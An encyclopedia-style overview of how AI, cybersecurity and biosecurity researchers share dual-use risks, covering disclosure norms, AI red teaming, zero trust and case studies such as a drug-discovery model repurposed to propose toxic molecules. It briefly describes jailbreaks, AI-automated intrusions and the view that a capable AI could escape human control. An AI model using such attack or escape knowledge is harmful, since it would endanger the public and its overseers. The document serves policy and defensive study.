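# Collaboration between AI, cybersecurity and biosecurity researchers on shared dual-use risks

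## The three fields and where their risks meet

Artificial intelligence (AI), computer security and biotechnology are separate fields with their own journals, training and habits. All three produce dual-use knowledge, which can be used for good or harm. A program that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or a criminal break in. A model that predicts how proteins behave can speed up the search for a medicine or a toxin. The fields also depend on one another more than they used to. Laboratories run on networked software, biologists design molecules with AI, and AI companies test what an attacker could learn from their products about pathogens or computer networks. A weakness in one field can therefore create a risk in another, and researchers have tried to address such risks together since the mid-2010s.

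### Who works in each field, and against whom

Cybersecurity employs software engineers, network administrators and people who respond to break-ins. Many independent researchers also look for flaws in other people's products. Richardson, Connell and colleagues (2019), in *Cyberbiosecurity*, describe the job as protecting the hardware, software and information in computer systems from theft and damage, and their services from disruption. Attackers are usually criminals after money or groups that work for a state. Attacks happen all the time, so defenders have many real incidents to learn from.

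Biosecurity consists of measures against the deliberate misuse of biological agents, knowledge and equipment. Microbiologists, public-health officials, laboratory managers, arms-control specialists and police officers work in the field to protect humans, animals, crops and the environment. They worry about state weapons programmes, terrorists, and laboratory staff who already have access to dangerous agents. MacIntyre, Engells and colleagues (2017), in *Converging and emerging threats to health security*, count insiders among the known risks and add that researchers and security staff at advanced biomedical laboratories too often get on badly. Known attacks are rare, and an attack may not be recognised as one. When followers of the Rajneesh movement spread salmonella in Oregon in 1984, public-health officials ridiculed the local politician who suspected bioterrorism.

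AI differs from the other two fields in that its researchers disagree about who the attacker is. Many have in mind a person who misuses a model, such as a fraudster or a hacker. Others guard the model itself against outsiders who corrupt its training data or hide instructions in a web page that it will read. Others fear that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control and become the threat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which grew out of workshops with more than 300 participants, sorts opinion on AI into three views: a "mirage" that people overrate, a powerful but "normal technology", and an emerging "autonomous power". The main threat is still a human being, perhaps with better tools, on the normal-technology view, but may be the machine on the autonomous-power view. A biosecurity expert who joins an AI project should find out early which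 view her colleagues hold, since it changes what they will count as a safeguard.

### A common vocabulary

Some words mean different things in different fields. For example, "safe" describes a laboratory that nothing dangerous escapes from, but an AI system that does what its designers intended. The terms below come up wherever the three groups work together.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
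|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | Said of knowledge, tools or materials that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends | A locksmithing course, which suits the locksmith and the burglar |
| Convergence | The growing dependence of AI, computing and biotechnology on one another, so that a change in one alters the risks of another | A car whose brakes depend on software, so that a programmer's mistake becomes a mechanic's problem |
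| Biosecurity | Measures against the deliberate misuse of biological agents, knowledge and equipment | A laboratory that locks its freezer and logs who takes out a vial, much as a pharmacy does with strong painkillers |
| Information hazard | A risk that arises because true information spreads to people who could do harm with it | Mentioning on a crowded bus that the spare key is under the flowerpot |
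| Vulnerability | A weakness in a system that someone could exploit | A window that does not latch |
| Threat model | A stated account of who might attack, with what means, by what route and to what end | A cyclist who buys a lock after asking who steals bikes on her street, and with what tools |
| Red teaming | Authorised testing of a system by people who play the attacker | A shop that pays someone to try shoplifting and report how it went |
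| Coordinated vulnerability disclosure | Telling those who can fix a weakness first, and the public only after a fix or an agreed delay | A tenant who finds that one key opens every flat, and tells the landlord before the neighbours |
| Biological design tool | An AI model trained on biological data that predicts or proposes molecules or genetic sequences | A phone's word suggestions, with the building blocks of proteins in place of words |
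| DNA synthesis screening | Checks by sellers of made-to-order DNA or RNA on the order and on the customer | A pharmacist who looks at the prescription and at the person holding it |
| Uplift | The added ability that a tool or a piece of information gives a user, compared with what the user could do without it | How much better a beginner cooks with a tutor on the phone than with a cookbook alone |
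| Tiered access | Releasing sensitive data or methods in levels, with stricter checks on the person asking at each higher level | A library with open shelves, a members' reading room and a vault for scholars with references |
| Information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) | A body through which the organisations of one sector exchange warnings about threats and incidents | Shopkeepers who message one another about forged banknotes |
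| Open-weight model | An AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's control | A recipe in a newspaper, which the cook can no longer take back |

Outsiders often confuse biosecurity with biosafety. In the systematic review *Cyber-biological convergence* (2024), biosafety means the containment of microbes and, later, of genetically modified organisms, while biosecurity concerns theft and misuse. Neither definition covers computers. Even some specialists use "biosecurity" loosely to include accidental release.

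### Three links between the fields

General-purpose chat models can help with biology by gathering scattered literature, applying it to the user's question and suggesting why an experiment failed. Biological design tools are narrower and propose new molecules or sequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, describes an early demonstration with a chemical tool designed to make molecules less toxic. Trivial changes turned it into a tool for making them more toxic. AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision, can now operate such specialised tools from plain-language instructions. It is unclear how much this helps beginners, and many AI-generated designs fail in laboratory tests.

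The link between AI and software flaws is easier to see, because attackers and defenders can search for flaws in the same way. Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a memory-corruption flaw in a widely used database engine. Flaws of this kind can let an attacker take over a computer. Google's engineers wanted to repair it, but an attacker with an equally good tool could have found the flaw and used it to break in. The outcome then depends on whether users get the repair before they are attacked.

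Software flaws also create biological risks. Laboratories increasingly hand routine work to robots, and Richardson and colleagues point out that if those robots are on a network, an intruder could remotely operate an automated biological production system. Intruders can also reach sensitive data, as in 2014, when they accessed millions of patient records in three large US health systems. Genetic sequences need particular care because people can turn them back into organisms. MacIntyre and colleagues recount that in 2017 Canadian scientists recreated an extinct relative of smallpox for about $100,000, using mail-order DNA. The companies that sell such DNA rely partly on software to spot dangerous orders, and that software can have vulnerabilities too. Microsoft researchers and their partners found one in the Paraphrase Project.

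The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* traces the risks to two sources, convergence by technology and convergence by security environment. The institute is a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, and it also funded the Federation's report. Convergence by technology seems to cover cases in which one tool feeds directly into another, as when a chat model runs a design tool or a stolen password opens a laboratory's control system. Convergence by security environment seems to cover cases in which the tools stay separate but affect the same rivals, institutions and crises. Ransomware that closes hospitals during an epidemic would belong here, even if the attackers know nothing about the pathogen. So would one of the institute's own examples, AI-generated disinformation that drives a nuclear crisis. The distinction has some practical use, since engineers can often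 repair a bad connection between two tools, whereas a hospital that faces two emergencies at once needs spare capacity and a plan.

The institute also claims that AI is "uniquely capable" of combining with other technologies and amplifying their risks. That seems too strong as an explanation of how the three fields became linked. An unprotected laboratory robot is dangerous with or without AI, and people were writing about that danger before chat models existed. The Federation of American Scientists makes a more careful argument. It treats risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, where threat covers the actors and their intentions and capabilities. It argues that AI can raise all three factors at once by making attackers more capable, making systems more complicated and harder to inspect, and leaving less time to respond. The Federation offers the formula only as a rule of thumb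 because the factors influence one another. For instance, attackers adapt to what defenders have just fixed.

### How the fields came to speak to one another

Each field first organised in response to its own scares. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by splicing genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had already voluntarily paused some of these experiments. At Asilomar they agreed to resume most of them, with containment matched to the estimated danger. The meeting dealt with accidents, and its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda.

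A comparable event in computer security came in November 1988, when a self-copying program written by a graduate student, Robert Morris, disabled thousands of machines on the early internet. The US defence research agency DARPA then funded a computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University to take reports, coordinate repairs and send warnings. Many countries and companies later set up similar teams.

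For a long time, biosecurity and cybersecurity researchers had little reason to work together. That began to change as biology came to rely on large datasets. In 2014 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the FBI and a United Nations crime research institute published a study of the security implications of big data in the life sciences. Between 2014 and 2016 the US National Academies held three workshops on related questions for the FBI. This work led to a name for the overlap between the fields, cyberbiosecurity. In *Cyberbiosecurity*, Murch, So and colleagues (2018) defined the new field as understanding the vulnerabilities that arise where the life sciences mix with computer systems, supply chains and infrastructure, and developing measures to prevent, investigate and attribute attacks on them. They complained that experts in biosecurity and cybersecurity generally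 did not know each other's domains, priorities or ways of thinking.

Their team had also examined a working plant that makes protein-based drugs for clinical trials, studying its production process, supply chain, information systems and buildings as one system, without tampering with any of them. They found weak points throughout. Some could be exploited only by an intruder on site, and a purely digital audit would probably have missed those. The team thought that fairly simple measures would often improve security considerably. It published only a top-level summary of the findings, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the problems were.

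In 2019, Richardson and colleagues called for meetings of experts from the relevant sciences and for mixed teams to brief government agencies. George (2019), in *The National Security Implications of Cyberbiosecurity*, observed that government departments around the world handled cyber and biological threats separately. In her view, even the US Department of Defense, which had large cyber commands and laboratories that work with highly dangerous pathogens, was doing too little where the two fields met. She wanted "translators", people with experience of both. Murch and DiEuliis (2019), in *Mapping the Cyberbiosecurity Enterprise*, introduced a collection of articles meant to establish the discipline and draw the two communities closer. Few people were writing on the subject, and Randall Murch co-wrote three of the four papers just named. The papers are mostly arguments that a problem exists,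 with little measurement of its size.

In February 2017, a workshop in Oxford brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) published the conclusions a year later in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They urged AI researchers to take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, to let it influence what they study, and to warn the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful application. They also recommended borrowing from fields with more mature methods, especially computer security, and listed red teaming, responsible disclosure of flaws in AI systems, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified) and secure hardware as areas to explore. For especially sensitive areas, they suggested assessing the risk of a result before publishing it. They organised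 the report around digital, physical and political security, with no separate heading for biology, which looks like a large omission today.

### What AI could do by 2026

In cybersecurity, Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use general-purpose AI in real operations, for example to analyse published vulnerabilities and write hacking tools. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. In a more controlled setting, the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, entrants' systems found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, according to Bengio and colleagues. Performance was uneven, though, and one system that finished in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking contest solved nothing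 in a professional one.

Their evidence runs to December 2025, and up to then nobody had reported a real attack that an AI system carried out from beginning to end without human help. Capabilities have advanced too fast since then to assume this is still true in late 2026. In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists described the leading systems as able to write and debug software, analyse scientific material and help users plan multi-step technical work, though with uneven results.

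Experts still disagree about how much difference this makes. Attacks have increased, but part of the increase may reflect better detection, and incident reports rarely show whether AI was the cause. Experts also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. Defenders can use AI to find flaws and repair them before attackers exploit them. But unlike attackers, they have to be sure the tool is reliable before they use it on a hospital network.

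The biological evidence comes mainly from tests. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. In 2025 several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Specialised biological AI tools have had less attention. A survey of 375 of them found safeguards of any kind in only 3%, and many of the capable ones are free to download. Researchers have already used one biological model to generate a substantially modified virus, although it infects only bacteria.

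The hardest question is whether any of this amounts to real uplift. In one recent study, people with an AI model that had no relevant safeguards did substantially better on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon than people with only the internet. Earlier studies found small effects or none, but they had few participants and used models that soon went out of date. Some experts think that obstacles such as equipment, regulated materials and difficult manual procedures still stop most novices. Others think that AI mainly makes trained people more efficient, which would be a different danger and require different defences. A direct experiment could settle much of this, but it might break national security law or the treaty against biological weapons, so researchers measure performance on harmless procedures and argue about what it implies. Computer-security researchers are not used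 to this restriction, because they can let an AI system attack a copy of a network and watch what happens.

### What a joint effort has to do

A group from the three fields has to begin by working out which of each field's practices suit the others. Computer-security researchers, for instance, generally expect to publish a flaw once a fix exists, but a biologist may have good reasons not to follow that practice. The members also need to teach one another enough to recognise dangers outside their own training, because a programmer will not know without help why a particular genetic sequence is sensitive, and a virologist may not realise that the sequencing machine is a computer on a network.

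After that they can assess a risk together, with one threat model and some agreement about what would count as evidence. If they find a weakness, somebody has to repair it, often at several companies at once and without alerting people who would exploit it. They must also decide how much to publish and who may see the rest. They need somewhere to send later reports of flaws, and a way to notice when a strange DNA order, a stolen password and a suspicious conversation with a chat model belong to the same plan. This takes money and cooperation from companies that may have other priorities, and many participants now think it will not happen reliably without legislation.

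## Which security practices carry over from one field to another

Computer-security researchers usually publish a flaw once the software's maker has had time to write a fix (a "patch"). In biosecurity, someone who notices a way to make a virus more dangerous may tell only a few people and never publish it. Each practice suits the field where it developed. AI researchers have had less time to develop their own practices and have borrowed mostly from computer security, where conditions may be quite different.

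### Why one field publishes and the other keeps quiet

Software has many flaws, and they are hard to keep secret. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) cites the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued in 2004 that public knowledge of a program's code helps defenders more than hackers, partly because news of a flaw prompts programmers to fix it. Without such news, a company could save money by leaving the flaw unfixed. Security researchers came to see publication as a way to make companies fix their flaws, and many still strongly defend it against firms that would rather hide them.

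Biosecurity took more from arms control, where people do not normally publish improvements to weapons. Corn's *What can cybersecurity learn from biosecurity?* discusses an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that traces biosecurity's outlook to nuclear strategy, with its treaties and its focus on weapons.

In 2023, Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who moved into biosecurity, compared the cultures of the two fields. Computer security admires people who attack any new system to see whether it breaks, keep digging when told to stop, and write up their methods so that others can find similar flaws. Kaufman thinks these habits have done computing a great deal of good but would be dangerous in biosecurity, because the fields differ in what people can do once they know of a weakness. A software company can repair its product, other programmers can avoid the same mistake, and users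 can protect themselves fairly cheaply in the meantime. Nobody maintains the human immune system or can send it an update. A specific remedy for a biological threat may take years, a general one may not exist, and stopgap measures can be ruinously expensive.

He added that biology also has an older tradition that is even more open than computer security. It dates from a time when the main threats were natural ones, such as influenza, which could not exploit published research.

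To show programmers the other side's view, Kaufman asked them to imagine a world that had automated its cars and surgery without ever developing computer security. A serious attacker could cause havoc there, but the few people with the skill choose to do other things. Publishing attack methods in that world would be disastrous. One reader objected that such a world could not last, because somebody would exploit the flaws for profit or amusement long before anyone wrote about them. Kaufman agreed that it was unrealistic and said he wanted only to show that a norm that works well in one field can fit badly in another. Another reader gave what may be the better reply, that an agreement among programmers to stay silent would soon collapse because computers protect money, whereas thieves have very little to gain from a pathogen.

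Other readers questioned the two fields' records. One pointed to the poor state of computer security worldwide and doubted that confidential sharing among governments, infrastructure operators and researchers would have turned out worse. That is hard to rule out, since nobody can run the history again. Another thought that biosecurity's silence protects institutions as well as the public. Many specialists depend on universities that carry out risky research, which makes them more like a company's own security department than like independent hackers, and a colleague who spoke bluntly might lose her standing. This objection seems to me<br>

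 hard to dismiss. It does not follow that dangerous details should be public, but a field that withholds them needs some outsider who is allowed to look.

"No vendor" is also a more accurate description of the human body than of the biotechnology industry. As Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* points out, people don't understand the body fully and can't alter it freely enough to secure it as they might secure code. But Think Global Health sees biotechnology moving from scattered laboratories to shared, standardised platforms, much as computing did, and a platform has an owner who can change it. The makers of DNA screening software can change their products too. After the Paraphrase Project, the makers of three of the four programs tested improved them, according to an account on Bruce Schneier's security blog.

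Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a cybersecurity practice, needs some adjustment for biosecurity. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi observe that weaknesses tend to affect several screening tools at once, because they come from changes in biological knowledge and problems in public data. Whoever finds one has to warn many toolmakers together. The researchers' consortium has written data-sharing agreements based on standard cybersecurity practice, according to the programme of a 2026 IEEE workshop.

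### What publication does for attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their analysis after a dispute in which both sides borrowed ideas from computer security. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first argued that such models were not dangerous. When he later released his own team's model, he accepted that they were, and argued that the danger was a reason for openness because researchers needed the tools to prepare defences. Aaron Gokaslan, who had copied GPT-2 as a student, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

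Shevlane and Dafoe reply that these arguments assume that a disclosed flaw can be patched. They ask whether publishing a given result would, on balance, increase or reduce deliberate misuse. They do not weigh the general benefits of open science, so a result might still be worth publishing even if doing so would increase misuse.

Publication helps attackers little if they would obtain the knowledge anyway, by working it out or getting it from one another. Researchers often add that some other group will publish soon, but Shevlane and Dafoe do not count this as a reason to publish, because if everyone reasoned that way, everyone would publish. They say a researcher should instead ask which decision she would want the whole field to make. They also warn against thinking only of the most capable attackers, since a foreign intelligence service may be able to reproduce a result that a small criminal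 group could not.

Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without money, equipment and experience. Defensive work can help attackers too, since a detector's design may show how to evade it. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Ready-made attack code widens the zone to include beginners. With an AI system, the ideas in a paper mainly help experts, the code helps people with less skill, and the trained model helps those who could not afford to train one.

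By this measure, biological publications should often help attackers less than software exploits do. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that an AI model can find and exploit a software flaw entirely on computers, whereas a biological attacker still has to work in a laboratory. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity practitioners who consider biological weapons hard to make. They also consider them poor weapons, because nobody can aim a virus or time its spread. She accepts that automated laboratories could change this. For now, the case for secrecy in biology has to rest largely on how many people an attack could kill and how weak the available defences are.

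Defenders, too, may already know what a publication would tell them. A warning is much more valuable when there are many hidden ways to misuse a technology than when there is one obvious way. Its value also depends on how many more people will start looking for a solution, and whether they can find one. A superficial flaw is easier to remove than one on which the whole system depends, and sometimes defenders can detect an attack but not stop it.

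A solution then has to reach the people who need it. A website's owner can change its code for everyone at once, and many programs update themselves, but locks have to be changed by hand. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer-security researcher, showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. He knew of no simple, fully effective remedy except giving up master keys, which would have meant changing locks all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe's most extreme example is nuclear engineering, where the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

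Whether to publish a particular piece of knowledge depends on how much it adds to attack and to defence, rather than on which side has the upper hand in the field. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a 2025 RAND report which concludes that biology currently favours the attacker, and compares this with computing, where a defender must close every hole because an attacker needs only one. If both fields favour attackers, that advantage cannot explain why one publishes and the other does not.

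### Two findings, with invented numbers

Suppose that 1,000 hospitals share a weakness (all figures here are invented). If the finding stays secret, no hospital repairs the weakness, and a few attackers discover it themselves and attack 0.4% of the hospitals each month. Publication raises the monthly rate to 1% of the hospitals that are still unrepaired. These rates are the same for two findings, so publishing either one gives attackers the same uplift. Finding A is a software flaw, and 95% of hospitals have the fix 30 days after publication. Finding B concerns the door locks, and only 5% of hospitals have replaced them two years after publication.

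| Invented figures | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals repaired after publication | 95% after 30 days | 5% after two years |
| Attacks in two years if secret | 96 | 96 |
| Attacks in two years if published | about 22 | 240 |
| Effect of publication | about 74 fewer | 144 more |

If researchers keep A or B secret, there are 96 attacks over two years (1,000 hospitals × 24 months × 0.4%). If they publish A, there are 10 attacks in the first month and 11.5 over the next 23 months, when only 50 hospitals remain exposed. If they publish B, all 1,000 hospitals stay exposed at the higher rate of 1% a month for the full two years, which leads to 240 attacks. Publication reduces attacks in this example if the average share of unrepaired hospitals is below 40% (0.4 ÷ 1). That average is about 9% for A and 100% for B.

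However, a quick fix does not always make publication the better choice. If attackers would hardly ever have found A on their own, and the rate under secrecy were 0.05%, secrecy would lead to only 12 attacks and publication would lead to more.

The example also shows why coordinated disclosure works for software but does little for locks. If the company and the hospitals repair A during a 30-day silence, attacks fall from about 22 to about 16. A 90-day delay for B only reduces attacks from 240 to 222. Repairing A and never announcing it would result in the fewest attacks, about 9, but only if hospitals installed an unexplained update just as quickly and a company under no deadline still wrote one. Computer-security researchers have learned to doubt both assumptions.

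### AI models fall between the two

Whether AI models can be patched like other software depends partly on who holds them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once, as with a website, but nobody can do that for an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. Even a company with full control may not have a complete fix.

In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe worried most about attacks on social habits. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice. Engineers can't patch that habit, and few people would want to give it up. Automatic detection might help, but it could require surveillance of ordinary calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good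 to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would.

Some AI misuse now targets systems that people can patch. SecureBio says Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to Claude Mythos, a model good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that they could repair their systems before its wider release. This applied coordinated disclosure to a model's abilities instead of a single flaw. SecureBio calls it an ad hoc success that depended on one company's choice. The approach would be harder to copy in biology, where early access to a dangerous model might help vaccine researchers but would not give them a vaccine in time.

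In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that testing AI systems for weaknesses should become a branch of cyber red teaming. Most of them work at Carnegie Mellon, which hosted the first computer emergency response team, so their preference for the older field is unsurprising. But they have evidence of a gap between the fields, from a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported the preparation, scanning and vulnerability analysis that normally come before a cyber attack, or any exploitation of ordinary software.

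An AI red team could take several things from its older counterpart:

- **A realistic threat model.** Researchers often celebrate a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules, without checking whether an attacker could have found the same material with a web search.
- **Rules of engagement.** Before a test, the host and the testers agree in writing on its scope, forbidden actions, legal protection and when the testers may publish. Many AI companies' terms of use give outside researchers no such protection.
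- **A duty on both sides.** Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its model, and OpenAI patched it. Google later released models with the same weakness, which better coordination might have prevented.
- **Maintained tools.** AI red teams mostly have research code that examines the model and ignores the software around it.

The approach is harder to apply to flaws that have no known fix. For more than a decade, researchers have studied small changes to images that make an AI system misread them, but have made little progress on preventing the errors. Sinha and colleagues point out that computing has a few such problems too. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general remedy, and neither does the insecure protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks. Engineers block the attacks they know about, make others harder to carry out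 and add further layers of defence.

For AI, Sinha and colleagues want reports to treat an unpatchable weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate instance. A company may be able to block an instance this week while the class remains exploitable for years, so reporting the weakness simply as "fixed" would mislead readers. They also expect longer delays before publication and more parties to consult, especially for open-weight models. The report should help the owner build a system that stays safe when the model fails, for example by denying the model access to sensitive files.

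Sinha and colleagues' advice on tools fits less well with this. They urge AI red teams to release attack tools openly, because public tools have helped defenders in computing find and patch flaws. If a flaw has no patch, an easy-to-use tool mainly widens the Goldilocks zone. They do ask for safety controls in the tools, but a team would still be wise to decide case by case whether to release one.

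Critics of merging AI security with cybersecurity want separate disclosure centres and reward schemes for AI flaws, and fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether the weakness is in the model or the software. Their argument is convincing for a joint test of a chatbot connected to a company's files, but less so for a model's knowledge of pathogens, where they themselves advise consulting virologists.

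### Zero trust in biology

Computer networks once had "castle-and-moat" security, which guarded the boundary and trusted everyone inside. Zero trust drops that assumption. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) lists its usual principles: verify every request, give users no more access than they need, and assume that an intruder is already inside. In *Perspective: Lessons from Cybersecurity for Biological AI Safety and Regulation*, a 2025 paper from a workshop at the AI conference NeurIPS, Wasi and Islam propose applying this approach to biology. They argue that lists of known pathogens cannot stop new ones that AI might help to design, so biosecurity should track designs securely, check continuously, test its own defences and share intelligence about threats.

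A computer network can check a password or a device against a record, but checking a new genetic sequence in the same way would require knowing what it does. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, consider reliable prediction of function out of reach. They propose checking the user instead, as banks check customers to prevent money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their scientists, and the tool's provider would keep monitoring how they used it. This could work alongside tiered access to sensitive data.

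There is another reason to put the checks outside the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that biological models have no representation of a user's intent and cannot refuse a request, so preventing misuse depends mostly on access controls and monitoring. Those controls work only if requests pass through a provider, so they cannot stop misuse of a biological design tool that someone has already downloaded.

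Zero trust also requires someone competent to decide what to allow. In a company, the security team blocks all software by default and approves programs one by one. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), which deals with devices that connect to the brain, questions whether patients could judge the safety of software for their own implants. A small laboratory with no security staff might have similar trouble judging the safety of design software or a networked instrument.

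"Assume breach" changes meaning the most when applied to biology. After an intrusion, a company can isolate the affected machines and restore its files, but a population can't be restored that way after a pathogen has spread. The principle there has to mean assuming that someone has got past the access checks and trying to detect them before they release a pathogen. A RAND report of August 2026 takes roughly this view, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. The report recommends combining access controls with systems that detect suspicious patterns across AI models, DNA sellers and other suppliers. It warns that access controls may not stop well-resourced groups such as states, which would have to be deterred.

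Other cybersecurity practices need much less adaptation, because a database of genomes can be protected in much the same way as any other database. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) recommends protecting public biological databases against tampering, so that their maintainers can detect false entries and restore the correct ones. It also recommends guarding unreleased model weights against thieves and insiders.

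### What cybersecurity could learn from biosafety committees

Cybersecurity has also long borrowed ideas from biology. In *Challenges in cybersecurity* (2021), Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues looked for lessons in biological defence systems. Corn, who works in university cybersecurity, is more interested in how biologists run their buildings. He sat on a campus biosafety committee and found audited procedures for training, standards and incident reporting. He was startled by how seriously the researchers took them, which he says one never really sees in cybersecurity. He advises security staff to ask for a place on such a committee, where they can at least point out that a cyber attack on the ventilation might let infected mosquitoes escape.

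Much of this could transfer easily. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* lists safety training, near-miss reporting and physical containment among the biosafety measures that can also serve security. A software company can learn as much from a near miss as a laboratory can, for example when an engineer publishes a secret key by mistake and withdraws it within minutes. But Corn's evidence is his own experience, and committees have limits. GovAI expects AI to increase the number of hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories working at the margins of the usual rules. Software teams can also change a product several times a day, too often for a committee to approve each change.

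Reviewing projects before they start is another practice that AI researchers could borrow from biology. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) suggest in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that early assessment might reduce the need to restrict publication later, and compare it with the boards that review research on human subjects. They acknowledge that this is difficult because much AI research produces general abilities, and nobody can list all their uses in advance. A board could give more useful advice on a plan to train a model on virus genomes than on a plan to make a model better at reasoning. Corn warns that cybersecurity could drift into static rules and box-ticking.

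### Practices that transfer and practices that do not

| Practice | From and to | Does it transfer? | Reason, or change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules of engagement for a test | Cybersecurity to AI and biosecurity | Yes | Host and testers need agreed limits in any field |
| Protection of databases and model weights | Cybersecurity to biology | Yes | The files need the same protection whatever they contain |
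| Training, audits and near-miss reports | Biosafety to cybersecurity and AI | Yes | Routine changes to software need lighter checks |
| Coordinated disclosure | Cybersecurity to AI | With changes | Longer delays, more parties, and separate reports for a class of flaw and each attack |
| Coordinated disclosure | Cybersecurity to DNA screening software | With changes | One weakness may affect many makers, who need the warning together |
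| Zero trust | Cybersecurity to biology | With changes | Check the user, because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence does |
| Assuming a breach | Cybersecurity to biology | With changes | Detection has to come before a release, since there is no backup to restore |
| Early access for defenders | Cybersecurity to biology | With changes | Useful only if the defenders can act on what they learn in time |
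| Review before research begins | Biology to AI | With changes | Suits projects with a specific danger better than work on general abilities |
| Open release of attack tools | Cybersecurity to AI | With changes | Decide case by case, and hold back tools for flaws that have no fix |
| Publication after a fixed 90 days | Cybersecurity to pathogen research | No | A vaccine or other remedy may take years or never arrive |
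| A working attack as proof of a flaw | Cybersecurity to pathogen research | No | The proof could itself be a dangerous organism |
| Leaving users to protect themselves | Cybersecurity to pathogen research | No | Individuals have few cheap and effective defences |

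## Teaching scientists the dual-use risks of each other's fields

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small American company that uses AI to look for new medicines. The organisers of a 2021 Swiss arms-control conference asked its scientists for a talk on how someone could misuse such software. The scientists had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins, but the question was new to them. While preparing the talk, they tried this on their own system, and within hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent. They made none of them. They then published a warning to their colleagues in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence, as King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) recounts.

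The scientists had been vaguely aware of security worries about pathogens and toxic chemicals, but they worked mostly on computers and thought the worries applied to people who handle such materials. They already knew enough chemistry and had the software they needed to see the danger, but nobody had asked them to look. Nobody tested whether the molecules were as toxic as predicted, or how hard they would be to make, so the case is better evidence about the scientists' training than about how easily someone could build a weapon.

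According to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Switzerland started the conference series, Spiez CONVERGENCE, in 2014 to follow how advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. Two of the four people who wrote the warning came from outside the company. Filippa Lentzos studies science and international security at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi worked at Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues returned to the subject that July in *A teachable moment for dual-use* (2022).

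In the same month, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team, brought the case to computer-security researchers in a 20-minute talk at ToorCamp, a gathering of hackers. In *Securing AI systems with dual-use capabilities*, Ladish (2022) asked whether his audience's long experience of arguing over when to disclose software flaws could help with AI systems that might find weaknesses in computers and in living things. The lesson had passed from arms control to drug discovery to computer security in about a year, but only because one company received an invitation and one security engineer took an interest in the result.

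### What scientists and students already know

Since the 2000s, studies have found that life scientists have little awareness of dual-use risks. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* lists research with that result from eight countries, including the United States, Kenya and Ukraine. According to *Microorganisms*, this is unsurprising because formal life-science courses seldom cover biosecurity. Awareness varies within biology. In the Swiss discussions described in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, people who worked with harmful infectious agents said they thought about misuse when they designed their experiments. Participants believed awareness was low elsewhere, even among biosafety officers and institute managers.

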